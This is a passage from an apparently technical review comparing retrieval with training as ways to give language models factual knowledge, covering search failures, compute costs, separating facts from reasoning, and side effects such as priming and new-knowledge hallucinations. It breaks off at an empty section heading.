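But retrieval helps with more than recall. In the five models trained from scratch, it improved results on science and mathematics questions as much as using 6.2 times the computation would have, on average, compared with 2.5 times for the humanities. Fang and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt may let a model do more processing as well as give it more stored facts.

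### Direct comparisons of training and retrieval

Early comparisons of training and retrieval mostly used questions about single facts. Yang and colleagues cite one by Ovadia and colleagues, *Fine-tuning or retrieval?*, as an example of work that often found retrieval at least as good as training when a question needs outside knowledge. In their own study, from January 2026, Yang and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter models on questions that combine several facts. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 10,000 of these four-option questions about events of 2024, which the models' pretraining data did not cover.

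Mistral 7B answered 27.6% of the questions correctly on its own, barely better than guessing. It scored 32.0% after continued pretraining on the articles, 65.4% with retrieval, and 81.3% after fine-tuning on questions and answers. The four setups ranked in the same order for the other two models.

Fine-tuning did better partly because of how the researchers designed the test. They trained the models on questions from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on questions from GPT-4, but both sets were about the same passages, so the training questions may have included facts that were also in the test. Fine-tuning also gave the models a new output layer for choosing among the answer options.

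The experiment's design also favoured retrieval. Each question came from a single 200-token passage, so one retrieved chunk could contain every fact needed for the answer. Continued pretraining changed only a small set of added weights and used the original articles, without the rewritten versions that make such training much more effective.

The result can also depend on how the datastore divides its text. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains compressed models, which round each weight to one of 16 levels. The method moves a weight only within the range that rounds to the same level, so the model's published file stays the same and the new knowledge ships in a separate file.

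Liu and colleagues took their facts from PopQA, a 2022 set of 14,000 questions based on the database Wikidata. PopQA records how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject. They chose 2,000 facts about subjects with fewer than 300 views a month and stated each fact in three sentences. They trained the models on these sentences and also put the sentences in a datastore with 200,000 unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. In a second datastore, they placed each sentence in the middle of one of those paragraphs, to imitate a collection cut into chunks.

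The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Qwen3. Both kinds of search returned five results.

| Source of the facts | 1.7B, separate sentences | 1.7B, chunks | 4B, separate sentences | 4B, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 15.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Keyword search | 97.7 | 73.8 | 98.3 | 74.9 |
| Vector search | 98.7 | 40.5 | 98.9 | 41.6 |
| Right passages supplied | 98.4 | 97.5 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
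| Training | 81.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Training and keyword search | 97.2 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 92.1 |

With separate sentences, retrieval clearly beat training, and the smaller model answered 97% of the questions with a single keyword search result. With chunks, training beat both kinds of search. Almost all of the drop in retrieval's accuracy came from searches that failed to find the right chunks, since the models answered about 98% of the questions when the researchers supplied those chunks.

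The chunked datastore was unusually hard to search, though, because the paragraph surrounding each fact was about a different subject. In a real document, the surrounding text is usually about the same subject and helps a search find the fact.

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, removed search from the comparison by putting each fact directly in the model's prompt. The test used Qwen3.8-27B and 100 facts, and for the training route, Saka trained part of the model on each fact 20 times. When asked questions in the usual chat format, the model answered 80% correctly with the fact in its prompt and 30% from its weights.

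The result reversed when the questions used a plain question-and-answer layout like the one in training. The model answered 53% correctly with the fact in its prompt. It answered every question correctly from its weights when the original wording was used, and 78% when the questions were reworded. Saka concludes that training had taught the model to complete a pattern, and that the model could recall the fact only within that pattern. The training repeated a single wording, which is a poor way to teach a fact, so the 30% is weak evidence of what better training could achieve.

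*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on the same 2021 copy of Wikipedia. One version of each model retrieved five passages from it for each question, while another was pretrained further on it. The table gives scores out of 100 on five standard tests.

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 20.6 | 29.3 | 57.7 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
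| with retrieval | 22.6 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 35.5 | 29.8 |
| with continued pretraining | 12.2 | 34.1 | 61.2 | 29.2 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 32.6 | 65.3 | 25.6 | 15.4 |
| with retrieval | 20.2 | 25.9 | 64.9 | 23.9 | 16.3 |
| with continued pretraining | 20.1 | 36.3 | 65.5 | 26.1 | 15.4 |

Retrieval raised Mistral's scores on the three tests where training had lowered them, and lowered its scores on the other two. The largest gain was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Retrieval lowered four of Llama's five scores. Both models were probably pretrained on most of Wikipedia, so this comparison is better evidence about each method's side effects than about learning new facts.

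Lu and colleagues' own system had the best average for both models. It adds two trained memories and a small store of questions and answers to an unchanged model. But the stored questions came from the training portions of the same benchmarks, an advantage that ordinary retrieval and continued pretraining didn't have.

### Why searches miss

Sometimes the datastore doesn't contain the fact. Fang and colleagues tested several versions of Wikipedia as the datastore for SimpleQA. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55.4% of the questions correctly with a widely used copy from November 2023, and 69.0% with their own copy from June 2025. Part of the difference came from the age of the copies, but the standard copies had also lost many tables, bullet points and information boxes. Adding the pages outside Wikipedia that SimpleQA's writers had cited as sources raised the score to 85.2%. Adding large amounts of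 irrelevant web text did little harm.

Even if the fact is in the datastore, the search may fail because of how the software split the documents into chunks. *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025) reports that on TechQA, a set of technical questions, the first search result was the right one 16.5% of the time with chunks of 128 tokens and 61.3% with chunks of 512. Other collections did better with small chunks. The best size also depends on the search model, since one model worked best with chunks of 64 tokens and another with 1,024. A developer therefore can't pick a good size without testing it on the actual documents.

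More elaborate chunking methods can add a title or summary to each chunk so that it makes sense on its own. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) finds that methods that need a language model or extra embeddings take much longer to build the index. Cutting by token count is fast and becomes much more competitive when the search can return 100 results for a later step to sort.

Another weakness of vector search is that it represents a whole chunk by a single vector. If one sentence in a long paragraph names an obscure novel's author, the vector will mostly reflect the other sentences. This probably explains much of the drop in Liu and colleagues' test. With chunks, the top five results contained the answer for 49% of the questions using vector search and 80% using keyword search, which can match a rare name wherever it occurs.

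Using one vector per passage also limits which passages a search can return together. Suppose each vector has two numbers and a length of 1, so all the passages lie on a circle. A query is another point on the circle, and the two passages closest to it are always neighbours. With 100 passages there are 4,950 possible pairs, but at most 100 of them can be the top two results. Vectors with more numbers allow many more combinations, and those in Singh and colleagues' study had 4,096. But each passage still has only one position, which the search model computes before anyone asks a question.

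Search failures matter most for questions that need two passages. If a search has an 80% chance of finding each one, and the chances are independent, it finds both only 64% of the time. The second passage may also share no words with the question. Answering "Where was the mayor of Tarnwick born?" requires a passage about Nora Fell, the mayor, but the question doesn't include her name. A model that controls its own searches can find her name first and then search for it.

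Liu and colleagues tested a model on two-step questions about newly approved drugs, with three keyword search results per question. The model answered 86% correctly when the datastore contained only the relevant sentences, and 68% when it also contained 200,000 unrelated paragraphs. After training on the facts, the model answered 96% correctly with only one retrieved sentence. But many of the training sentences stated both facts needed for an answer, so some of the questions didn't require two steps.

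### What each route costs

Retrieval takes compute before it can answer any questions, because a model has to turn the whole datastore into vectors. Singh and colleagues estimate that a model uses about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads and 6 for each token it trains on. Their search model has 8 billion parameters, so embedding a datastore of 20 billion tokens took 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations. That is about half as many as they used to train their 1-billion-parameter model and a quarter as many as for the 3-billion-parameter one. The datastore also takes up about 4 gigabytes for the compressed vectors and up to 80 for the text, whereas training on new text doesn't have to make the model any larger.

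Retrieval then adds a cost to every question. In Liu and colleagues' test, a prompt with the right chunks averaged 754 tokens, while the trained model needed only 75. For a model with 8 billion parameters, reading the 679 extra tokens takes

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 679 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹³ operations.

For comparison, EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens of training text. One pass over that text with a model of the same size takes

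6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 455 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

On these figures, training becomes cheaper after about 2 million questions. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of writing the 455 million tokens, which would raise the number, and the costs of indexing and searching, which would lower it. A company with a popular product could pass 2 million questions quickly, but few companies would get that many about one set of internal documents. If the documents change every month, the count starts again with each round of training.

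Retrieval slows a model's responses, and users notice delay more than computation. Lu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model took 32 milliseconds to produce its first token without retrieval and 135 with it. Its output also fell from 53 tokens a second to 25. The extra tenth of a second hardly matters for a single search, but it adds up when a model searches many times.

A model that processes fewer tokens can still take longer to answer. Liu and colleagues' trained 4-billion-parameter model took 0.71 seconds per question, compared with 0.39 seconds for the original model with five retrieved chunks. This is probably because their software has to combine the changes from training, which are stored in a separate file, with the compressed weights. Ordinary training wouldn't cause this delay.

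Facts are easier to update in a retrieval store than in a model's weights. For each of their models, Lu and colleagues took 200 facts the model had got wrong and added them to its store of questions and answers. Exact answers rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and 99.5% for Mistral, with no further training. Only one of 400 previously correct answers changed. However, the test repeated the stored questions word for word, so it doesn't show how well the system would handle new wordings.

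Repeated training had much worse results. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on four sets of 500 facts in turn, its recall of the first set fell from 51% to 16%. It learned only 30% of the fourth set, partly because their method leaves less room for each new update. With earlier material mixed into the training, the model kept 85% of what it had learned from the first set after five later updates, compared with 19% without it. But developers then have to keep the old documents and train on some of them again with each update.

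### An experiment with a leading model

The largest model in these studies has about 78 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. The results may not hold for the leading models, which already know far more and are better at running their own searches. A developer of such a model could find out by comparing training and retrieval on a large collection of documents published after the model's training data ended.

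The developer would compare five versions of the model:

1. the original model with no access to the documents
2. the original model with the right passages in its prompt
3. the original model with a search tool and the documents as its datastore
4. a model trained on many rewritings of the documents
5. the trained model with the search tool

Comparing the second version with the third would show how many errors come from searching. The documents should keep their tables and ordinary layout, and the question writers shouldn't see how the software divides the text.

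Some questions should ask for single facts, and others should require information from several documents. The most important tasks would require a fact without asking for it, like the request for a letter to Tarnwick's council. Supporters of training expect it to have its greatest advantage on these tasks, but the comparisons above consist almost entirely of direct questions.

The test should also give training and retrieval the same budget, including the cost of answering, and compare them at several numbers of questions. After a month, the developer would replace some of the facts and run the test again. If the trained model did better on the indirect tasks than the model that searches, that would support the main argument for putting knowledge in the weights. If the model that searches did just as well, developers could choose between them based mostly on cost and how often their facts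 change.

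## Whether factual knowledge can be removed without harming reasoning

If a model that searches for facts can match one trained on them, developers could leave specific facts out of the weights, which might allow a much smaller model. This assumes that developers can separate the parts of the network used for facts from those used for reasoning. Ordinary training mixes the two, and *Digital Metabolism* (2026) locates the overlap in the feed-forward weights.

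A fair test of whether removing factual knowledge harms reasoning has to supply the missing facts, because a model that never learned where Napoleon was born can't answer a question about his birthplace, however well it reasons. If such a model reasons as well as an ordinary one when the facts are in its prompt, lacking that knowledge hasn't harmed its reasoning. In everyday use, though, users don't usually put the right facts in the prompt, so the model must also be able to find them.

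### Switching off a memory table

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with an Engram table, then turned the table off and ran the benchmarks again. By Kellogg's calculations from their chart, scores fell 56 to 71% on factual recall, 33 to 64% on algorithmic reasoning, and 7 to 19% on reading comprehension. The results for recall and reading comprehension would be expected if the table held the facts and the layers did the reasoning, but the drop in algorithmic reasoning would not. The largest drop in that group was on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the score fell as much as on a typical test of recall.

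Kellogg suggests that the table may hold some procedural knowledge, such as when to use the formula for the slope of a line. It probably also helps the model understand the question. Scores fell by 38% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 56% on MGSM, which translates some of the same problems into ten languages. The mathematics is the same in both, so the extra loss probably comes from the language.

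Muting a table removes its contents, but it also disrupts the layers trained to use its vectors, which now receive hidden states unlike any in training. Cheng and colleagues warn that this mismatch adds noise on tasks that mix several abilities, and they base their conclusions on factual recall and reading comprehension.

Their earlier comparison shows how large the effect could be. They don't specify which model they muted. If it was the one with the 5.7-billion-parameter table, its scores after the losses would be those in the third column below. The last column shows the scores of a model of equal size that never had a table.

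| Test | With table | Table muted (calculated) | Trained without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general facts) | 50.7 | 15 | 48.8 |
| C3 (reading) | 63.6 | 59 | 60.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 55.9 | 37 | 50.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.6 | 38 | 58.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 30.7 | 11 | 28.3 |

A model can score about 51 on BBH without a table, so most of the drop to 37 happens because this model had learned to rely on one. The model in the last column keeps its facts in its other weights, so its score doesn't measure reasoning without facts either. To find out what reasoning requires, researchers have to train a model without the facts from the start.

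### Training a model without the facts

Zhao and colleagues partly tested this with their LMLM, a language model that learns to look facts up instead of predicting them. They compared LMLMs with standard models of the same size on five multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Across four pairs of models, the LMLMs averaged 37.0 to 37.8% and the standard models 36.3 to 37.7%.

Moving facts to a database did not visibly lower the models' scores on these tests, but random guessing would score 30.7%, so the models had little ability to begin with. Zhao and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. The LMLMs also kept many facts in their weights. With the database disconnected, the largest one correctly completed 38.5% of the factual statements in T-REx, compared with 52.0% for its standard counterpart.

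In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) used software to replace each name of a person, place or organisation in the training text with a placeholder, such as PERSON184, that stayed the same throughout a document. They left numbers and dates unchanged. They trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the text without names, and fine-tuned both on each benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

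| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (facts), no passage supplied | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia), no passage supplied | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| SQuAD, passage supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 43.1 | 48.3 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 66.7 | 71.6 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 75.0 | 80.7 |

Recall collapsed, while reading and common-sense reasoning improved. Recall collapsed partly because the software also replaces names in the test questions, and nobody could answer "Where was PERSON1 born?" without a passage. Placeholders may also make answers easier to find in a passage, since the answer to a question asking for a person's name will usually be a PERSON placeholder.

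The improvement in reasoning is still good evidence that a small model can do without facts about named people and places. But the training text kept most general knowledge, so a model can learn from it that mayors win elections and that ice melts, even if it never learns who the mayor of Tarnwick is. The experiment therefore doesn't test a model that lacks general knowledge as well.

### Where facts and reasoning sit in the weights

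In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also looked for facts and reasoning inside ordinary models, by separating weights according to how many different texts depend on them. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage has high curvature in a few directions, but these differ from passage to passage, so the curvature mostly disappears when averaged over many texts. Directions that many texts share keep a high average curvature.

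To estimate this average, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through a model. For a weight matrix W, they recorded the vectors a that enter it and the gradients g at its output, which measure how the loss responds to changes there. They averaged these into two matrices, A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]. If vⱼ are the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ, and uᵢ are those of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, then W is a sum of simple pieces:

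W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

The estimated curvature of each piece is λᵢμⱼ. The edit selects pieces from highest curvature to lowest until they account for 60% of the total curvature, then deletes the rest. For example, if the λ values are 4 and 1 and the μ values are 3 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total of 20, so the edit deletes the other three.

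Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The edited model kept these shares of its original scores:

| Task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still do logic after an edit that almost stopped it from reciting memorised text, so at least some memorised material can be separated from some reasoning. However, the model also kept most of its factual knowledge. The edit mainly harmed recall of rare facts. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on each country's largest city hardly changed. The edit also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

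The edit harmed mathematics more than factual recall, as muting the table did on some of Cheng and colleagues' tests. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised sums or whether exact calculation needs specialised weights that few other tasks use. Either way, the damage seems to be mostly to arithmetic, for which a developer could give the model a calculator.

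A single fact may also be stored in several places. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) tracked 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, during the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers asked the model about each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model had one store of facts, then after learning a fact in one format, it should soon be able to recall it in every other format it could handle. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it did not recall the fact when expected.

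They then searched other models for small groups of weights needed to recall a fact in one format but not in others. In one set of results, on countries' official languages, switching off such a group lowered accuracy by 29 to 89% in its own format and by at most 8% in other formats and on other facts. The models could often still recover the answer by reasoning step by step, apparently using the groups for other formats.

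A developer who removes a fact from a finished model in one format may leave it intact in another, which makes removal harder. This difficulty doesn't show that removal harms reasoning. The small effect on other facts suggests that targeted removal is possible, but Elhelo and colleagues looked at simple relations, and a developer would have to repeat their search for every fact and format.

### The documents behind facts and reasoning

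In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced the difference to the training data. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model, they estimated how much each document had raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer.

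The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The influential documents for the mathematical questions often demonstrated a method. For all 20 questions that required the larger model to calculate the slope of a line, the top 100 documents included some with the formula or program code for it. A document that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others.

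Procedures and facts seem to come largely from different documents, which supports the idea of a cognitive core that keeps procedures and drops facts. But the study by Ruis and colleagues covers only simple arithmetic, slopes and linear equations. They also sampled only a small part of the training data, and they acknowledge that they may have missed rare documents containing the answers. They consider this unlikely, because the sample did include documents with answers to many of the arithmetic steps, and those ranked low in influence.

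Later researchers have tried teaching models procedures first. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models train on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved later training in several areas. Because the models still learn facts in the second stage, the result shows that reasoning can begin to develop without facts, but it doesn't show how far reasoning can develop without them.

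### Searching without background knowledge

Even if a model can reason without specific facts, it still has to find the ones it needs. One objection to a small model is that searching well takes knowledge, because the model must detect missing information, write a useful query and evaluate the results.

Suppose a patient takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and two weeks ago started taking tarvoxil, a fictional new antifungal. The patient's legs now ache, and the doctor asks a model which painkiller to prescribe. A good answer would warn that the two drugs may be interacting, because simvastatin can damage muscle if too much builds up in the blood. A model that lacks this fact may search only for painkillers.

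A model that does suspect an interaction may find nothing when it searches for both drug names, because tarvoxil is new. Tarvoxil's label says that it strongly inhibits CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. The model will see why this matters only if it knows, or thinks to check, that the body uses CYP3A4 to break down simvastatin. The search might also return a report that patients took tarvoxil safely with pravastatin, another cholesterol drug. That is weak evidence that tarvoxil is safe with simvastatin, because the body hardly uses CYP3A4 to break down pravastatin.

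All these specific facts would fit in a database, in entries such as (simvastatin, enzyme) → CYP3A4. If a developer also gave a small model a rule to look up the side effects and enzymes of every drug a question mentions, the model could find the danger without having memorised anything about either drug. It would still need the general knowledge that one drug can stop the body from clearing another.

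The objection is therefore weak when someone has foreseen the problem and written a rule for it, but stronger otherwise. A large model might make the connection unprompted, although Calderon and colleagues found that even leading models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

Some experimental evidence favours the model with less knowledge. Cohen and colleagues gave their 1.7-billion-parameter models, trained on 10 billion tokens, the same tool for searching Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the model trained without names used the tool for 56% of the questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. It also scored higher (44.9 against 38.2) and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5%). A model that remembers less may be less likely to answer from memory. But these questions ask for a fact directly, so they don't test whether a model would identify a danger that the doctor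 hadn't mentioned.

Experiments with larger models show how much search performance can depend on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave 11 models the same tools for searching and reading the web, and tested them on questions that were harder to answer from memory. The models scored lower than on older benchmarks, and their ranking changed. Part of their higher scores on the older benchmarks probably came from recalling a likely answer and using search to check it.

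*Delegate or Pay* (2026) measured how large a model has to be to direct a search through a knowledge graph, a database of entities linked by relations. Models with 4 billion parameters could read the results well enough, but directing the search required about 27 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.1 points lower than the main system, and a 2-billion-parameter model scored 18.7 points lower. The largest model tested did no better than a model less than half its size.

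These results suggest that a core with a billion parameters is too small, at least for this kind of search. The smaller models may have failed because they are worse at planning and following instructions, rather than because they know fewer facts. The levelling off suggests that beyond some point, knowing more no longer helps a model search this database.

### Separating knowledge from size

To separate the effect of knowledge from that of size, a developer would have to train two large models that differ only in the specific facts they learn. The largest pair that Cohen and colleagues trained has 3 billion parameters, well below the 27 billion that a model seems to need to direct a search. Both models should have at least 27 billion parameters and train on the same text with the same amount of computation. The developer would leave specific facts out of the loss when training one of them,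 as Zhao and colleagues did, and then give both models the same search tool, datastore and calculator.

The developer would first question the models without tools, in several formats, to check that one of them lacks the facts. The developer would then give the models hard reasoning problems with every necessary fact in the prompt. If the model without the facts did worse, reasoning would depend on having facts in the weights.

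If the two models did equally well, the developer could move on to tasks like the doctor's question, where the prompt doesn't mention what to look up. A gap only on those tasks would mean that facts can be separated from reasoning but still help a model search. Further versions could omit only rare facts, or omit general medical knowledge as well, to measure how much background a model needs to find the rest.

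## How training on facts changes behaviour elsewhere

Taking facts out of the weights might harm a model's reasoning, but training on facts can also change the model's answers and behaviour on unrelated prompts, because the model uses the same weights for everything else it does. The people who chose the training text may not foresee these changes.

A single layer is enough to show why training on one prompt affects others. Suppose the layer multiplies a hidden state h by a matrix of weights W, and training on an example should move the output in the direction e. A simple training step adds η e hᵀ to W, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. On a different prompt, with hidden state h′, the output then changes by

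η e (h·h′)

If both hidden states have length 1 and h·h′ is 0.6, the second prompt gets 60% of the change intended for the first. The hidden states for "the mayor of Tarnwick is" and "the mayor of Aldport is" are probably similar, so training on Nora Fell's election can also make the model more likely to name her as the mayor of Aldport. Developers want some of this spread because it lets a model answer questions worded in ways it has never seen, but they can't easily choose how far the change spreads.

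### New facts that turn up in the wrong places

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how a new fact spreads to prompts where it doesn't belong. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. The texts ranged from plain true statements to randomly shuffled words. They trained a model on one text at a time, inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of otherwise ordinary training, and repeated this with PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models.

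One text linked the feeling of joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used vermilion to describe sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. To measure it, they took a set of sentence openings on the same theme as the keyword and compared the keyword's probability before and after training:

priming score = average of P_after(keyword | opening) / P_before(keyword | opening)

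If the probability of "vermilion" after an opening about sand rises from 0.01% to 1%, that opening contributes a ratio of 100. A rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 gives the same ratio, so users might not notice any change even when the score is high. Openings on other themes, such as countries or jobs, showed much less priming.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was. A text usually caused priming if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in 1,000 before training, and caused very little if the probability was higher. This pattern held in all three model families, during both fine-tuning and continued pretraining, and appeared after the model had seen a text only three times. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when the researchers put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them.

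News is often surprising in this sense. A model trained on twelve years of articles about Owen Hatch will give "Nora Fell" a very low probability, so her name is a good candidate for priming.

Sun and colleagues found two remedies. In the first, a developer rewrites the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, it worked better than plain rewording or adding the logical consequences of the text. EntiGraph and similar methods surround each fact with related material, so they may also limit priming.

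The second remedy discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2 this lowered priming by a median of 96%, while the model still memorised the text and predicted Wikipedia as well as before. The researchers found this method by accident and can't explain why it works.

### More invented answers after training on unfamiliar facts

Training on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using a PaLM 2 model and questions about real people, places and organisations. They counted a fact as unknown if the original model never gave the right answer across ten different prompts, with several answers sampled for each. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on one kind of question, and tested them on other questions. The table gives the percentage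 of correct answers at each copy's best point in training and after 50 passes over the data.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Formerly reliable answers, best point | Formerly reliable answers, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
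| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The last two columns cover test questions that the original model had always answered correctly. After 50 training passes over unfamiliar facts, the model got almost half of them wrong.

In sets that mixed both kinds of fact, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and the damage came as it learned them. A simple formula explained 86% of the variation in accuracy:

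accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole fine-tuning set. If the set has equal numbers of both, a model that has learned only the known half should score 36.9 + 3.65 ≈ 40.6. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4. Unknown examples also lowered scores on questions about kinds of fact absent from the fine-tuning set, but by less.

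Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, and so did removing the examples that contained facts the model didn't already know. Both remedies work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so they don't help a developer who wants to teach it those facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two-thirds of them. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four kinds of fact. When every question about one kind, such as universities, concerned people absent from the earlier training, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, even for people included in that training. Accuracy on real questions from Wikidata fell too. Fine-tuning on a small set of facts of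 one kind, all unfamiliar, did more harm than fine-tuning on a larger set that included some familiar ones.

The researchers traced the errors to a shift in the model's attention. After training on unfamiliar facts, the model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the words around it. When they added a penalty that kept attention close to its original pattern, the model made fewer errors both on the kind of fact it had trained on and on the Wikidata questions, which suggests that the shift is one cause of the errors.

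One study tested whether errors from training on facts spread through shared meaning or shared wording. Accuracy fell by 26% on the reasoning task that used unfamiliar facts. On tasks with similar wording, it fell by 19% if the meaning was the same and 17% if it was different. On tasks with different wording, it fell by only 6 to 7%, whatever the meaning. A developer who checks only related topics may therefore miss errors on unrelated tasks with similar wording.

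One way to limit the loss of accuracy on old facts is to finish training with facts the model already knows. When familiar facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. The same facts helped much less when they were shuffled in with the rest of the data.

### Sudden changes with the data mix

Whether a model learns a set of facts at all can depend on the other text in its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes from scratch. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25% of the mix, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's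 accuracy was near zero when they made up 30% of the mix and reached 80% when they made up 40%.

Longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model knew almost nothing even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests with junk data, 1,000 exposures made up for most of the loss. The results may differ because web text, unlike junk, contains patterns worth using a small model's limited capacity to learn.

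Gu and colleagues explain the jump as the result of competition for that capacity. Training reduces the average loss over the whole mix, so a model does best if it spends each bit of capacity where it lowers that average the most. Let r be the share of biographies, p the frequency of each fact within them, and M the model's capacity. If the loss on web text falls with capacity as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, one more bit is worth:

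- r·p if the model spends it on a biography
- (1 − r)·αA/M^(α+1) if the model spends it on web text

The model starts to learn biographies only when using another bit of capacity on them would lower the average loss more than using it on web text. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that another bit would lower a small model's loss on biographies by p = 4 and its loss on web text by 1. If biographies make up 10% of the training data, the bit lowers the average loss by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 when used on biographies and by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 when used on web text, so the model doesn't learn the biographies. At 25%, the reductions are 1.0 and 0.75, so it starts to learn them.

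A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so another bit of capacity might lower its loss there by only 0.4. If biographies make up 10% of the training mix, using that bit for web text lowers the overall loss by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, less than the 0.4 from using it for a biography. The larger model therefore learns facts that the smaller one does not, from the same mix. The change is abrupt because all the biographies are equally valuable, so once one is worth storing, the others are too, until capacity runs out.

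The formula also implies that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). The researchers predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the web-text loss and measured 1.152 in a separate experiment. At the measured exponent, a model with ten times the capacity can learn facts about 14 times rarer. In three families of released models tested on real questions from PopQA, the popularity a fact needed before a model knew it also fell roughly as a power law with model size.

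These jumps make it hard to use tests on a small model to predict what a large one will learn. They also mean that discarding some biographies can help a model learn more of them. With the 410-million-parameter model, the researchers discarded a random 44% of the biographies and repeated the rest more often to keep the biographies' overall share the same. Accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 40%. When they discarded only 37.5%, it stayed near zero. Adding short summaries of the key facts worked even better on real Wikipedia biographies. With summaries totalling 30% of the original text's length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

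The jumps should be less visible in real collections, because the facts in them differ in frequency and difficulty and so cross the threshold at different points. But training on facts can lower a model's performance on other tasks even if the model never learns those facts. The biographies lowered the 410-million-parameter model's scores on general tests by about 2 points at a share of 30%, although it learned almost none of them.

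### Broad misconduct from narrow data

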